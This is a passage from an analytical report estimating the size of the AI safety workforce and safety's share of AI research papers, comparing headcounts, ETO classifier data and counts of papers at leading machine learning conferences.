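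80,000 Hours now gives a much higher figure. Its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* cites the 2025 total of 1,100 but says this is probably too low, because it includes only organisations that explicitly brand themselves as working on AI safety. The article estimates that "a few thousand people" now work on major risks from AI, though not all of them focus on systems that might seek power. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* repeats the estimate. Neither article lists organisations or gives a confidence interval, so the estimate is closer to an informed judgement than to a count.

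If "a few thousand" is taken as 3,000, the new figure is two and a half times the January 2023 estimate of 1,200 people in direct and complementary roles. Both roles belong in the comparison because the new figure covers everyone who works on major AI risks, which probably includes many people whom the earlier estimate put in complementary roles. Comparing it with only the 400 people in direct roles would suggest that the field had grown sevenfold or more.

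A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter asked him how many people worked on each kind of risk. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that for misalignment he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands", and that he thought many of the other risks received less attention. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster but had not published them.

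The paper collection gives a similar number. If safety organisations and their funders supported 150 of the 954 papers, and the other papers each took as much researcher time, the 604 technical FTEs in McAleese's table would correspond to about 3,800 across the whole field. Equal time per paper is a generous assumption, since many of the other researchers probably wrote one safety paper among several on different subjects.

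No one appears to have published an organisation-by-organisation count for 2026, but training programmes give some idea of recent growth. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete safety research fellowships that year, about twice McAleese's total for the entire field in 2025. Many of these fellowships last only a few months, and jobs afterwards are limited. MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but the share may be lower for less selective or shorter programmes. If even a third of the 2026 fellows stay, they will add around 700 or 800 people, which would quickly make the 2025 count out of date.

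### Calculating the share

Peng reported nearly 200,000 authors with high-impact papers, which can serve as the smaller estimate of the AI workforce. The larger estimate adds an allowance for China to Stanford HAI's count of 523,000 authors and inventors, which excludes China. Stanford HAI's figure for the United States is 3.5 times the 63,000 that TMTPOST gives from the study of high-impact authors. Multiplying that study's 52,000 Chinese researchers by the same factor adds 182,000, for a total of about 705,000.

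Neither source has a comparable figure for 2022, so the calculation assumes a growth rate. According to TMTPOST, China's AI research workforce grew from under 10,000 in 2015 to 52,000 in 2024, or at least 20% a year. At 20% a year, a workforce grows by a factor of 1.73 in three years. Dividing the later figures by 1.73 gives about 116,000 and 408,000 AI researchers in 2022.

| | Safety workers | AI workforce | Safety share |
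|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, low | 400 | 408,000 | 0.10% |
| 2022, technical only | 300 | 116,000 | 0.26% |
| 2022, high | 1,200 | 116,000 | 1.0% |
| 2025, low | 1,104 | 705,000 | 0.16% |
| 2025, technical only | 604 | 200,000 | 0.30% |
| 2025, high | 3,000 | 200,000 | 1.5% |

The low rows use McAleese's totals and the larger workforce figure. The high rows use 80,000 Hours' estimates, including complementary roles in 2022, and the smaller workforce figure. The technical rows come closest to comparing researchers with researchers, because they leave out policy staff and campaigners, who would rarely appear in a count of scientific authors.

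On these figures, between one in 600 and one in 70 people in AI research worked on safety in 2025. McAleese's count of 400 people working on safety in 2022, against 116,000 researchers, gives a ratio of 1 to 290, close to the 1 to 300 often cited in public debate. All the shares are probably a little low, because McAleese counts full-time equivalents while the workforce figures count every researcher as one person, however little time they spend on AI.

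### Has the share risen?

The high estimate for 2022 is far above the low estimate for 2025, so the ranges alone cannot show whether the share rose or fell. The direction depends only on whether the number of safety researchers grew faster than the AI workforce, not on the workforce's absolute size. If the same definition of the workforce applies in both years, an error that doubles the 2025 workforce estimate also doubles the 2022 estimate, and cancels out.

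The table below shows the factor by which safety's share changed between 2022 and 2025 under different assumptions. A number above 1 means the share rose.

| Growth of safety staff | AI workforce grew 9% a year | 20% a year | 35% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% a year (2025 table, by founding date) | 1.21 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 21% a year (McAleese's fitted curve) | 1.37 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 26% a year (technical FTEs, 300 to 604) | 1.55 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
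| 40% a year (all FTEs, 400 to 1,104) | 2.13 | 1.60 | 1.12 |

The 9% column assumes that the workforce grew as fast as the AI literature as a whole. The 35% column follows a commenter on McAleese's post, who argued that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than safety research. The commenter cited OpenAI's growth from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and a claim that the number of machine learning papers doubles every two years. The number of papers at the leading conferences grew more slowly, by about 26% a year over the decade to 2024, and OpenAI's headcount includes sales staff, lawyers and others who don't do research. So 35% is plausible for the companies that build the most advanced systems, but too high for AI research in general.

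Whether safety's share rose or fell therefore depends on which reasonable assumptions are used. Measured against AI researchers in general, it probably rose between 2022 and 2025. At 20% workforce growth, the share falls only in the top row, which assumes that every organisation already had its 2025 staff in 2022. Correcting that would raise the growth of safety staff. So would counting the academics and company employees missing from the list, if their numbers have grown as fast as the paper collection suggests. Correcting for the wider search for non-technical staff would lower the growth, but only in the 40% row. The share seems most likely to have risen by between a tenth and a half of its 2022 level over the three years, while remaining below one percent.

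The evidence that safety's share has risen is stronger over a longer period. From 2015 to 2025, the number of technical safety staff grew roughly 11-fold if the field started with 56 people, or 20-fold if it started with 30. The AI workforce would have grown about sixfold at 20% a year, or about tenfold if it kept pace with the number of papers at leading conferences. Safety's share rises under all four combinations of these estimates, though only by about 7% in the least favourable one.

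AI safety may well have lost ground relative to the staff of the leading AI companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies have on the order of 5,000 researchers. The estimate is based partly on the contributor lists in companies' technical papers, such as the 177 names listed for Alibaba's Qwen3 model, but the paper notes that Anthropic and xAI publish too little to be counted this way. The ratio of the 604 technical safety FTEs to these 5,000 researchers is about 1 to 8. This is not a share, because most of the 604 work outside those companies. There is no matching estimate for 2022, but if the companies' research staff grew by 35% a year, they had about 2,000 researchers then, and McAleese's figure of 300 technical safety researchers would give a ratio of about 1 to 7.

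## Safety papers across the whole AI literature

Counting papers avoids the main weakness of the headcounts, which is that they leave out academics who belong to no safety organisation. The largest count comes from ETO, part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's growth figures show that safety's yearly share of AI research nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, although ETO has twice put safety at about 2% of all AI research.

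### How ETO counts

ETO starts with a database of more than 280 million scholarly articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the database combines five sources, including OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and covers working papers and preprints as well as peer-reviewed work. One program, trained on the subject tags of arXiv preprints, identifies the AI research, and another identifies the safety research within it. Both work mainly from titles and abstracts in English.

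ETO calls the definition "broad by design". An article counts if its main subject is how to make AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world use while causing as little harm as possible. It includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, monitoring and control, and the testing of deployed systems. It excludes most work on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness should mean, surveys of researchers, and research agendas. Policy research is also less likely to qualify.

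The count is broad, but it leaves out some work that a narrow definition of safety includes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) might well fail the test because it is a research agenda. Much of the governance work in McAleese's headcount would probably fail too.

To build the safety classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as relevant to safety or not. They then wrote or selected 83 simple rules, most of them based on particular words or dates. Software combined the rules to assign provisional labels to a larger set of articles, and ETO trained the final classifier on those labels. In a test against the staff's markings, 73% of the articles the classifier flagged were relevant to safety, and it found 80% of the safety articles.

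Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles using the same written definition, and they agreed with the original label 75% of the time. A classifier trained to reproduce such labels can't be expected to do much better.

### What ETO found

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from 2024, covered 2017 to 2022. Its update a year later, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covered 2018 to 2023. ETO's online dashboard, the Research Almanac, now covers 2019 to 2024.

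| Period | Safety articles | Growth, first year to last | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | 2% (ETO) |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | about 2% (ETO) |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (calculated) | see countries below | about 3% (calculated) |

The last row comes from the Almanac's country tables. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. It also lists 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of all AI articles, which implies about 1.85 million. Safety articles are therefore about 3% of AI articles, or between 2.9% and 3.2% allowing for the rounding of the percentages. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* supports the AI total because it reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research.

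The older shares were probably closer to 2.5% than to 2%. For 2017–2022, the 30,000 safety articles were 2.5% of the roughly 1.2 million AI articles ETO counted. For 2018–2023, the 45,000 safety articles would round down to 2% only if there were more than 1.8 million AI articles. There were probably fewer, since the later and busier period of 2019–2024 had only slightly more than 1.8 million.

In ETO's 2025 update, the average safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16, so safety's share of AI citations was about 1.75 times its share of AI articles.

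### Was the share flat?

Two averages of about 2% don't show that the share stayed flat. The periods 2017–2022 and 2018–2023 overlap in five of their six years, so their averages would be similar even if the share were changing quickly. Rounding to a whole percentage hides most of the remaining difference.

Between 2017 and 2022, the number of AI safety articles grew by 315%, or 4.15-fold, while the number of all AI articles grew by 121%, or 2.21-fold. Safety's yearly share of AI articles therefore rose by 88% (4.15 / 2.21 = 1.88). On a natural logarithmic scale, the field's overall growth accounts for a little over half of safety's growth (0.79 of 1.42), and safety's rising share accounts for the remaining 0.63.

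If the numbers of safety papers and of all AI papers each grew at a steady rate, safety's share was about 1.7% in 2017 and 3.2% in 2022. Growth was surely less steady, but the same total growth would still have nearly doubled the share.

ETO's update gives the growth of safety articles for 2018–2023, but not of AI articles overall. Safety articles grew 4.12-fold, or about 33% a year, so their share of AI research rose unless AI research grew at least as fast. In 2017–2022, AI research grew by about 17% a year. If it grew at the same rate in 2018–2023, safety's share rose by 86%. Even if AI research had tripled, the share would have risen by 37%.

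Readers can use ETO's data to calculate safety's share of AI articles for each year. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* provides yearly AI article counts for each country, and Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds them into world totals for 2016 to 2024. Those totals count an article once for each country its authors work in, so they are too high to use as the denominator for ETO's worldwide safety count. It would be cleaner to count both safety and AI articles from the same list, using the safety labels ETO has released for papers in OpenAlex and describes in its *Documentation* for that dataset.

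The result also depends on which part of AI safety is compared with. Between 2017 and 2022, computer vision research grew by 121%, language processing by 104% and robotics by 54%, so safety research grew faster than all three. It almost certainly grew more slowly than research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. ETO counted more than 130,000 articles on these models in 2019–2024, with growth of 886%. Of the ten countries with the most safety articles, only India increased its safety output that fast. For readers worried about the most capable systems, language model research is a more relevant comparison than a total that includes robotics and medical imaging.

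### Growth by country

The Almanac's tables allow the same test for nine countries that appear in both the safety and AI lists. In the table below, the change in share is the growth factor of safety articles divided by that of AI articles.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Safety growth | AI growth | Change in yearly share | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | ×1.2 | 4.5% |
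| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | ×2.1 | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | ×1.7 | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | ×1.5 | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | ×5.1 | 1.2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 43% | ×1.7 | 3.4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 11% | ×1.9 | 2.9% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 70% | ×1.6 | 2.5% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 14% | ×2.0 | 1.6% |

Safety's share of AI research rose in all nine countries in the table. Safety output grew more slowly in the United States than in any of the others, but American AI research also grew slowly, so safety's share there still rose by about a fifth. The United States also had the highest average share.

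India's growth of 1,481% partly reflects a small starting point. If output grew at a steady rate, Indian researchers published about 65 safety articles in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2024. Indian safety articles average 13 citations, compared with 48 for American ones, and 4% of them are among the most-cited tenth of safety articles, compared with 14% of American ones. Some of the gap exists because the Indian articles tend to be newer and have had less time to collect citations.

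Assuming steady growth in each country, safety's share of AI articles across all nine combined rose from about 2.0% in 2019 to 2.9% in 2024. This 1.4-fold increase is smaller than in most of the individual countries because China and India, where safety's share is low, produce a growing part of the world's AI research. Even if safety's share rises in both countries, their growing output holds down the world average as long as their AI articles are less likely than American ones to be about safety.

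Comparing the American share of safety articles across editions of the Almanac would be misleading. American authors contributed to 40% of safety articles in the 2024 edition, 30% in the 2025 edition and 21% in the current one. The 2025 edition's share corresponds to about 13,500 articles for 2018–2023, while the current edition has 11,829 for 2019–2024. American output was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total.

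The fall must come largely from changes in the data. In 2025, ETO dropped a commercial source, Web of Science, and lost about 7% of the publications in its dataset, according to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. It also corrected many authors' affiliations and warned that some countries' counts would fall. As with the AI Index, growth rates are more reliable when both years come from the same edition.

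Country shares from different editions should also be compared with care. Semafor, the news site that first reported ETO's 2% figure, said that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones in 2017–2021. The current averages are 4.5% and 1.5%, but the American share rose within the current edition, so the lower average doesn't show that American researchers lost interest.

### Where "1 to 3 percent" came from

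*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al.), published in *Science* in May 2024, popularized the estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety. A University of Oxford press release (2024) repeated the figure as evidence that safety research was "seriously lacking". The paper cites two sources for the estimate, ETO's Almanac and an earlier CSET study, but includes no count of its own and no calculation for the range.

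For the earlier study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups papers into clusters according to which papers cite one another. They searched for clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained terms such as "adversarial example" or "reward learning", and found 42. After reading titles and abstracts, they kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of a sample of papers seemed relevant to safety.

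The eight clusters held 15,197 papers, equal to 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in all clusters made up mostly of AI papers. Toner and Acharya concluded that safety may be less than 1% of AI research. They stressed that the clusters were an imperfect sample of safety research. They estimated that about 12,700 of the papers were relevant to safety, and they expected clusters on other subjects to contain plenty more.

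"Less than 1 percent" and ETO's 2% account for the lower and middle parts of the 1 to 3% range. The upper end presumably allows for error. Since both sources come from CSET, the range doesn't independently confirm ETO's figure. The range is also out of date, because Toner and Acharya drew their clusters from a version of the map that CSET replaced in August 2021.

The gap between under 1% and 2% isn't growth either. Toner and Acharya searched for three technical topics in papers from any year, while ETO used a wider definition and counted only recent articles. Both differences raise ETO's share.

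The cluster study also suggests that narrow safety research was then a small fraction of broad safety research. More than a quarter of the 15,197 papers were in one cluster about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model, such as a photo with a few altered pixels. Toner and Acharya found a separate cluster on the risks and future of advanced AI, but left it out of the eight because it was mostly not technical. It had 1,268 papers, less than 0.1% of the AI total, and they judged only 41% of them relevant to safety. This is not an estimate of the narrow share, because narrow safety papers also appeared in other clusters.

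Semafor pointed out that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which also funds AI safety work. ETO's broad definition of safety makes safety's share of the literature larger, which is some evidence that CSET wasn't trying to make safety look neglected.

### How far to trust the count

ETO warns that its classifier produces false positives. In testing, 73% of the articles it flagged were on safety, but that figure may be too high for the whole literature. The published test scores imply that about three in ten of the test articles were on safety. Among all AI articles, the proportion is closer to one in forty, so the classifier has far more chances to flag an irrelevant paper. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the other AI articles in 2017–2022, nearly 12,000 of the 30,000 flagged articles would be mistakes. After removing those and adding the fifth of safety articles that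 the classifier misses, safety's true share of AI articles would be about 1.9%.

If the error rate stayed constant, wrongly flagged articles would not create a false rise in safety's share. Their number would grow at the same pace as AI research, so the number of real safety articles must have grown even faster than the total number flagged.

The rules behind the classifier are a greater concern for the trend. Some of them used an article's publication year as a clue. If the final classifier learned to treat recent articles as more likely to be about safety, part of the measured growth comes from the method. Changes in vocabulary could instead cause growth to be understated. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) warn in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that keyword searches can become outdated. ETO introduced its safety category in May 2023, and rules written by then could easily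 miss terms that safety researchers adopted later.

Several other gaps affect the count:

- *Indexing delay.* Databases take time to add new work, and ETO treats the latest two years as possibly incomplete. This lowers measured growth for both safety and AI. It distorts the share only if safety articles arrive sooner or later than others.
- *Chinese-language research.* ETO has lost access to many Chinese sources, and its Almanac leaves out articles that have neither an English title nor an English abstract. Safety's share of China's English-language AI articles is about half the world average. If its share of the Chinese-language literature is similarly low, the true world share is below 3%.
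- *Unpublished research.* Companies keep much of their work private. The car-parts maker Robert Bosch is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, with 93, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. Companies also keep capabilities research private, so it is unclear whether publication counts make safety's share look too high or too low.
- *A low bar for inclusion.* A short working paper counts as much as a major result. This applies to both sides of the division, but it means that the share measures how many articles researchers write about safety, not how much they learn.

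The low bar for inclusion also means that the total counts many routine applications of AI in medicine, engineering and other fields. Safety's share has risen more steeply at the leading machine learning conferences, which are more selective and publish fewer such papers.

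## Safety papers at the leading machine learning conferences

Narrow safety research made up 0.3% of the papers at the three leading machine learning conferences in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026. ETO found that safety was only 2 to 3% of the whole AI literature, even though it defines safety more broadly. Most of the gap exists because ETO's figures average over years when safety papers were still rare.

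### Every paper at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

The conference figures come from a 2026 count of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The safety class covers misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems, so it is close to the narrow definition.

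The compilers adjusted the model's instructions until its classifications fitted their criteria. They published the instructions and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can check a classification. Their write-up gives no figure for how often a person or a second model agreed with the model's classifications.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
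| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2019 and 2025, the last year with all three conferences, the number of accepted papers grew 4.5-fold and the number of safety papers grew 83-fold, so safety's share rose 18-fold. The natural log of the number of safety papers rose by 4.41. About a third of that rise, 1.51, would have happened if safety had only kept pace with the conferences, and the other 2.90 is excess growth.

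These multiples depend on a very small starting figure. If the classifier had found 13 safety papers in 2019 instead of nine, the 18-fold rise would be less than 13-fold. The later figures are more reliable. From 2023 to 2024, the number of safety papers grew 3.7-fold, from 101 to 370, while the conferences grew by about a third.

The 2026 row lacks NeurIPS because the conference does not start until 6 December (NeurIPS, 2026). Including it is unlikely to change safety's share much, since the share has been similar at all three conferences. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 5,290 accepted papers in the main track. If the 2026 conference accepts as many and between 6% and 10% of them are on safety, the share for the full year will be between 7.6% and 8.8%.

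According to the totals in *Whose Safety?*, ICLR and ICML together accepted about 7,000 papers in 2025 and nearly 12,000 in 2026. Safety papers made up a larger share in 2026, even though the total had grown by about 70%.

### A second count at ten conferences

*Whose Safety?* covers 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 from ten conferences: the same three, the general AI conference AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics and society. It argues that AI safety research neglects racial harm. To test this, it deliberately uses the narrow definition of safety in the leading AI companies' safety frameworks.

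First, a newer version of the DeepSeek model sorted all the papers into four classes, keeping uncertain cases as safety or ethics. This produced 3,172 possible safety papers. A related model with longer instructions then assessed how central safety was to each of these and removed those in which it was a minor topic, which left 2,182.

Safety research grew from 34 papers (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. In each of those years, its share is within 0.3 percentage points of the share in the three-conference count. Ethics research stayed between 5% and 7% of papers throughout, and safety overtook it in 2025.

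The close match is weaker evidence than it would be if the two counts were independent. Of the 69,290 papers, 40,885 come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, so the counts largely cover the same papers. Both also relied on DeepSeek models, which sorted papers into nearly the same four classes from titles and abstracts alone. If these models tend to label papers as safety research when a specialist would not, both counts will be too high.

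The counts also differ on the main topics of early safety papers. In the three-conference count, the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, or resistance to adversarial examples. In *Whose Safety?*, 56% of the safety papers from 2020 were about understanding how models work. One count has only 26 papers and the other has 34, so a few borderline decisions could produce that difference.

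*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety and robustness topics had the steepest growth in both papers and citations, based on 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. This is more independent support because the study did not start with a definition of safety. An algorithm grouped papers with similar titles and abstracts into more than 300 topics, and a language model then named the topics.

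Xue and colleagues give no overall share for safety, and their 2025 data are incomplete (18,145 papers, compared with 25,538 for 2024). Their result supports the direction of the trend but is weak evidence of its size.

### How reliable the labels are

To check its labels, *Whose Safety?* ran samples of papers through Gemma 4, a model from a different family, with the same instructions. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage and 85% of the time on whether to confirm it in the second.

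Simple agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Two models that each approved 90% of papers at random would still agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the models agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 in the first stage, which researchers usually call almost perfect, and 0.46 in the second, which counts as moderate. The second figure implies that the models would have agreed on about 72% of papers by chance. They agreed on 85%, a gain of 13 percentage points out of a possible 28.

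Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, as it did here. An alternative, Gwet's AC1, uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average proportion of papers the two models approved. With π at about 0.84, chance agreement is only 27% and AC1 is 0.79. The second-stage labels are therefore usable but less certain than those from the first stage.

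One of the researchers also reviewed the disagreements between the two models by hand. In the first stage, the researcher agreed with the study's own model in only 12 of 30 cases. All 18 errors were papers that the model had kept and the researcher would have dropped, as expected from a screen designed to keep doubtful papers. In the second stage, the researcher agreed with the model in 29 of 34 cases. The review did not cover papers that both models got wrong in the same way.

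The apparent growth rate depends heavily on how strict the threshold is. The first-stage share, which uses a looser standard, is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the confirmed share in every year. The first-stage share of safety papers rose from between 2% and 2.5% in 2020 to around 8% in 2025, a three- to fourfold increase, compared with a 13-fold increase for confirmed papers. Both shares rose by about six percentage points, so the gain in points is a safer figure to quote than the multiple.

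### Broader definitions

The AI Index tracks a broader category, responsible AI, which includes privacy, fairness, transparency and explainability as well as security and safety. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the latest edition, reports that a keyword search of papers at six conferences found 329 in this category in 2019, 992 in 2023, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025.

The number of responsible AI papers at the six conferences rose 28.8% in 2024, while the total number of papers rose about 37%, based on the totals in *Whose Safety?*. The share of papers on responsible AI therefore fell from roughly 11.6% in 2023 to 10.9% in 2024, and then to 9.5% in 2025. The previous edition's summary, Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), took the 28.8% rise as a sign of the subject's growing importance to AI researchers.

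Two of the six conferences, FAccT and AIES, specialise in the ethics and social effects of AI. Stanford HAI reports that about 8% of papers at the four general conferences in 2025 were on responsible AI, and describes that share as flat since 2019. Over the same years, the share of papers on safety in the narrow sense rose from 0.3% to 6.1% at three of those four conferences.

One possible explanation is that the mix of research changed while the total kept pace with the conferences. The keyword data offer some support for this, as the number of papers on security and safety rose from 276 in 2023 to 641 in 2025, while the number on transparency and explainability rose only from 393 to 405.

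A changing mix cannot be the whole explanation, though, because *Whose Safety?* found that safety and ethics together rose from 5% of papers in 2020 to 12% in 2025. Keyword searches also pick up many irrelevant papers, and if these make up a steady fraction of all papers, they make real growth harder to see.

Counting keyword matches alone can greatly overstate the number of papers about safety or ethics. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 216 keywords related to safety or ethics and found 11,831 matches. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check whether safety or ethics was each matching paper's main topic. This check excluded 46% of the matches and left 6,442 papers, or 6.3% of the total.

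Roytburg and Miller checked 120 of Gemini's decisions by hand. One annotator agreed with Gemini on 109 and the other on 113, and the annotators agreed with each other on 111. Roytburg and Miller report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but that is 111 divided by 120, so the figure appears to be simple agreement with no correction for chance.

Roytburg and Miller count safety papers much more broadly than *Whose Safety?* does. *Whose Safety?* matched 4,317 papers that appear in both datasets. Of the papers that Roytburg and Miller labelled as safety, it gave only 27% the same label, and classed 31% as reliability and 32% as general machine learning. The two studies agreed far more on ethics, where 81% of the labels matched. So they differ mainly on whether work on robustness, uncertainty and explanation counts as safety.

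### Why the conferences show 8% and the whole literature 2%

The 8% and 2% figures differ in the papers searched, the definition of safety and the years covered. Changing one at a time gives a rough idea of how much each contributes to the gap.

| Papers searched | Years | Definition | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole AI literature (ETO) | 2019–2024 | Broad | about 3% |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (Roytburg and Miller) | 2020–2024, plus ICLR 2025 | Broad, with ethics | 6.0% |
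| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2020–2024, plus ICLR 2025 | Narrow | about 2.5% |
| ICLR and ICML | 2026 | Narrow | 8.3% |

The first row uses the share calculated from the latest edition of ETO's Almanac instead of ETO's older headline figure of 2%. The third row assumes that safety's share at ICLR in 2025 was 6.1%, the same as at the three conferences together.

Counting only papers at the leading conferences roughly doubles safety's share, from 3% to 6%, because these conferences publish few routine applications of AI. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because Roytburg and Miller count privacy research as safety research, while ETO leaves most of it out.

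The choice of definition has the opposite effect. At the same conferences in the same years, the narrow definition captures about 2.5% of papers, well under half the broad figure. The effect is far larger at the ethics conferences. Roytburg and Miller classify 92% of the papers at FAccT and AIES as safety or ethics, while *Whose Safety?* classifies fewer than 4% of the papers at those two conferences and a smaller one as safety.

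The effects of venue and definition nearly cancel out, so timing accounts for most of the difference between 8% at the conferences and 2% or 3% in the whole literature. Safety's share at the conferences in 2026 was more than three times its average for the earlier years. The share in the whole literature has probably also risen since 2024, so the current difference is probably smaller.

If narrow safety made up the same share of broad safety research across the whole AI literature as it does at the leading conferences, it would have been the subject of a little over 1% of AI articles in 2019–2024. This rough estimate is probably too high, because research on the most capable models is concentrated at those conferences.

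### How much of the rise is relabelling

Safety's share could rise because researchers do more safety work or because they describe the same work differently. Researchers making chatbots more useful might not have mentioned safety in the past, but might now open their paper with a sentence about alignment. A classifier that reads only the title and abstract could misclassify such a paper as safety research. The second stage in *Whose Safety?* partly guards against this by removing papers that treat safety as a side note, and the confirmed share still rose steeply.

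The classification rules can also move research into the safety category. *Whose Safety?* classifies work on attacks against image classifiers as reliability and work on attacks against large language models as safety. A researcher who altered pixels to fool a classifier in 2019 and wrote prompts to fool a chatbot in 2025 would have entered the safety category while studying much the same question.

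About a quarter of the safety papers in the three-conference count (584 of 2,328) are on adversarial robustness or red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. The number of these papers has grown partly because AI researchers in general have shifted to language models. The papers are still useful to people who worry about advanced systems, because they test the type of system those people worry about.

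Alignment training is the hardest topic to classify. It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop the technique, but companies now use it to make chatbots more helpful and pleasant. The number of preprints on RLHF and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and much of that work would probably exist even if nobody cared about safety.

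Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic, with 657 papers in the three-conference count. Alignment training has 457 and red-teaming 286. Together the three topics make up 60% of the safety papers in that count and 72% of those in *Whose Safety?*.

One way to test for relabelling is to remove the doubtful topics and see whether the share still rises. The table below removes them from the 2026 figure but keeps all nine safety papers in the 2019 figure, which makes the test stricter. The adjusted 2026 figure assumes the same mix of topics as in the whole period, which is reasonable because three quarters of the safety papers are from 2025 and 2026.

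| Safety papers included in 2026 | Share of accepted papers | Increase since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% | 25-fold |
| Without alignment training | 6.7% | 20-fold |
| Also without interpretability and red-teaming | 3.3% | 10-fold |
| Also without adversarial robustness | 2.3% | 7-fold |

Even the last row shows a large rise, though from only nine papers. Relabelling within these four topics therefore cannot explain the whole trend.

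Another test is to count only papers with ties to established safety groups, because these papers are less likely to have been labelled as safety work for convenience. The compilers of the three-conference count searched author affiliations and acknowledgements for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found ties in 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 and 150 of 954 in 2026, the figures used earlier to judge the safety headcounts. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations.

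Although these papers became a smaller part of safety research, their share of all accepted papers at the conferences rose nearly sevenfold, from 0.19% in 2019 to at least 1.25% in 2026. This comparison also has weaknesses, since the 2019 figure is based on five papers and the list includes organisations that did not exist that year.

A university group with ordinary government funding can do serious alignment research, so a paper's lack of ties to a safety organisation does not show that it is relabelled. Safety organisations have long hoped that more academics would take up the subject. Whether the newcomers' work reduces risk is a separate question. In *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former quantitative trader who built a database of nearly 4,000 papers concluded that most were not substantive, and thought that academics wrote the great majority to build reputations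 and careers. This is the opinion of one person new to the field, and the database's automated summaries were not designed to measure usefulness.

Relabeled ethics work does not appear to explain the growth in safety papers. In *Whose Safety?*, ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, slightly faster than papers overall. If many ethics researchers had started calling their work safety, ethics should have lost share. Relabeled work is more likely to have come from robustness and explainability, but the paper does not report their yearly shares.

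Some of the rise may also reflect safety research moving into the conferences from elsewhere. A keyword count of safety preprints on arXiv, the main repository for AI papers, rose 11-fold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Safety papers at the three conferences grew 24-fold over the same period. The comparison is rough because the two counts use different definitions, but safety researchers may have begun submitting more of their work to conferences, or reviewers may have become more willing to accept it.

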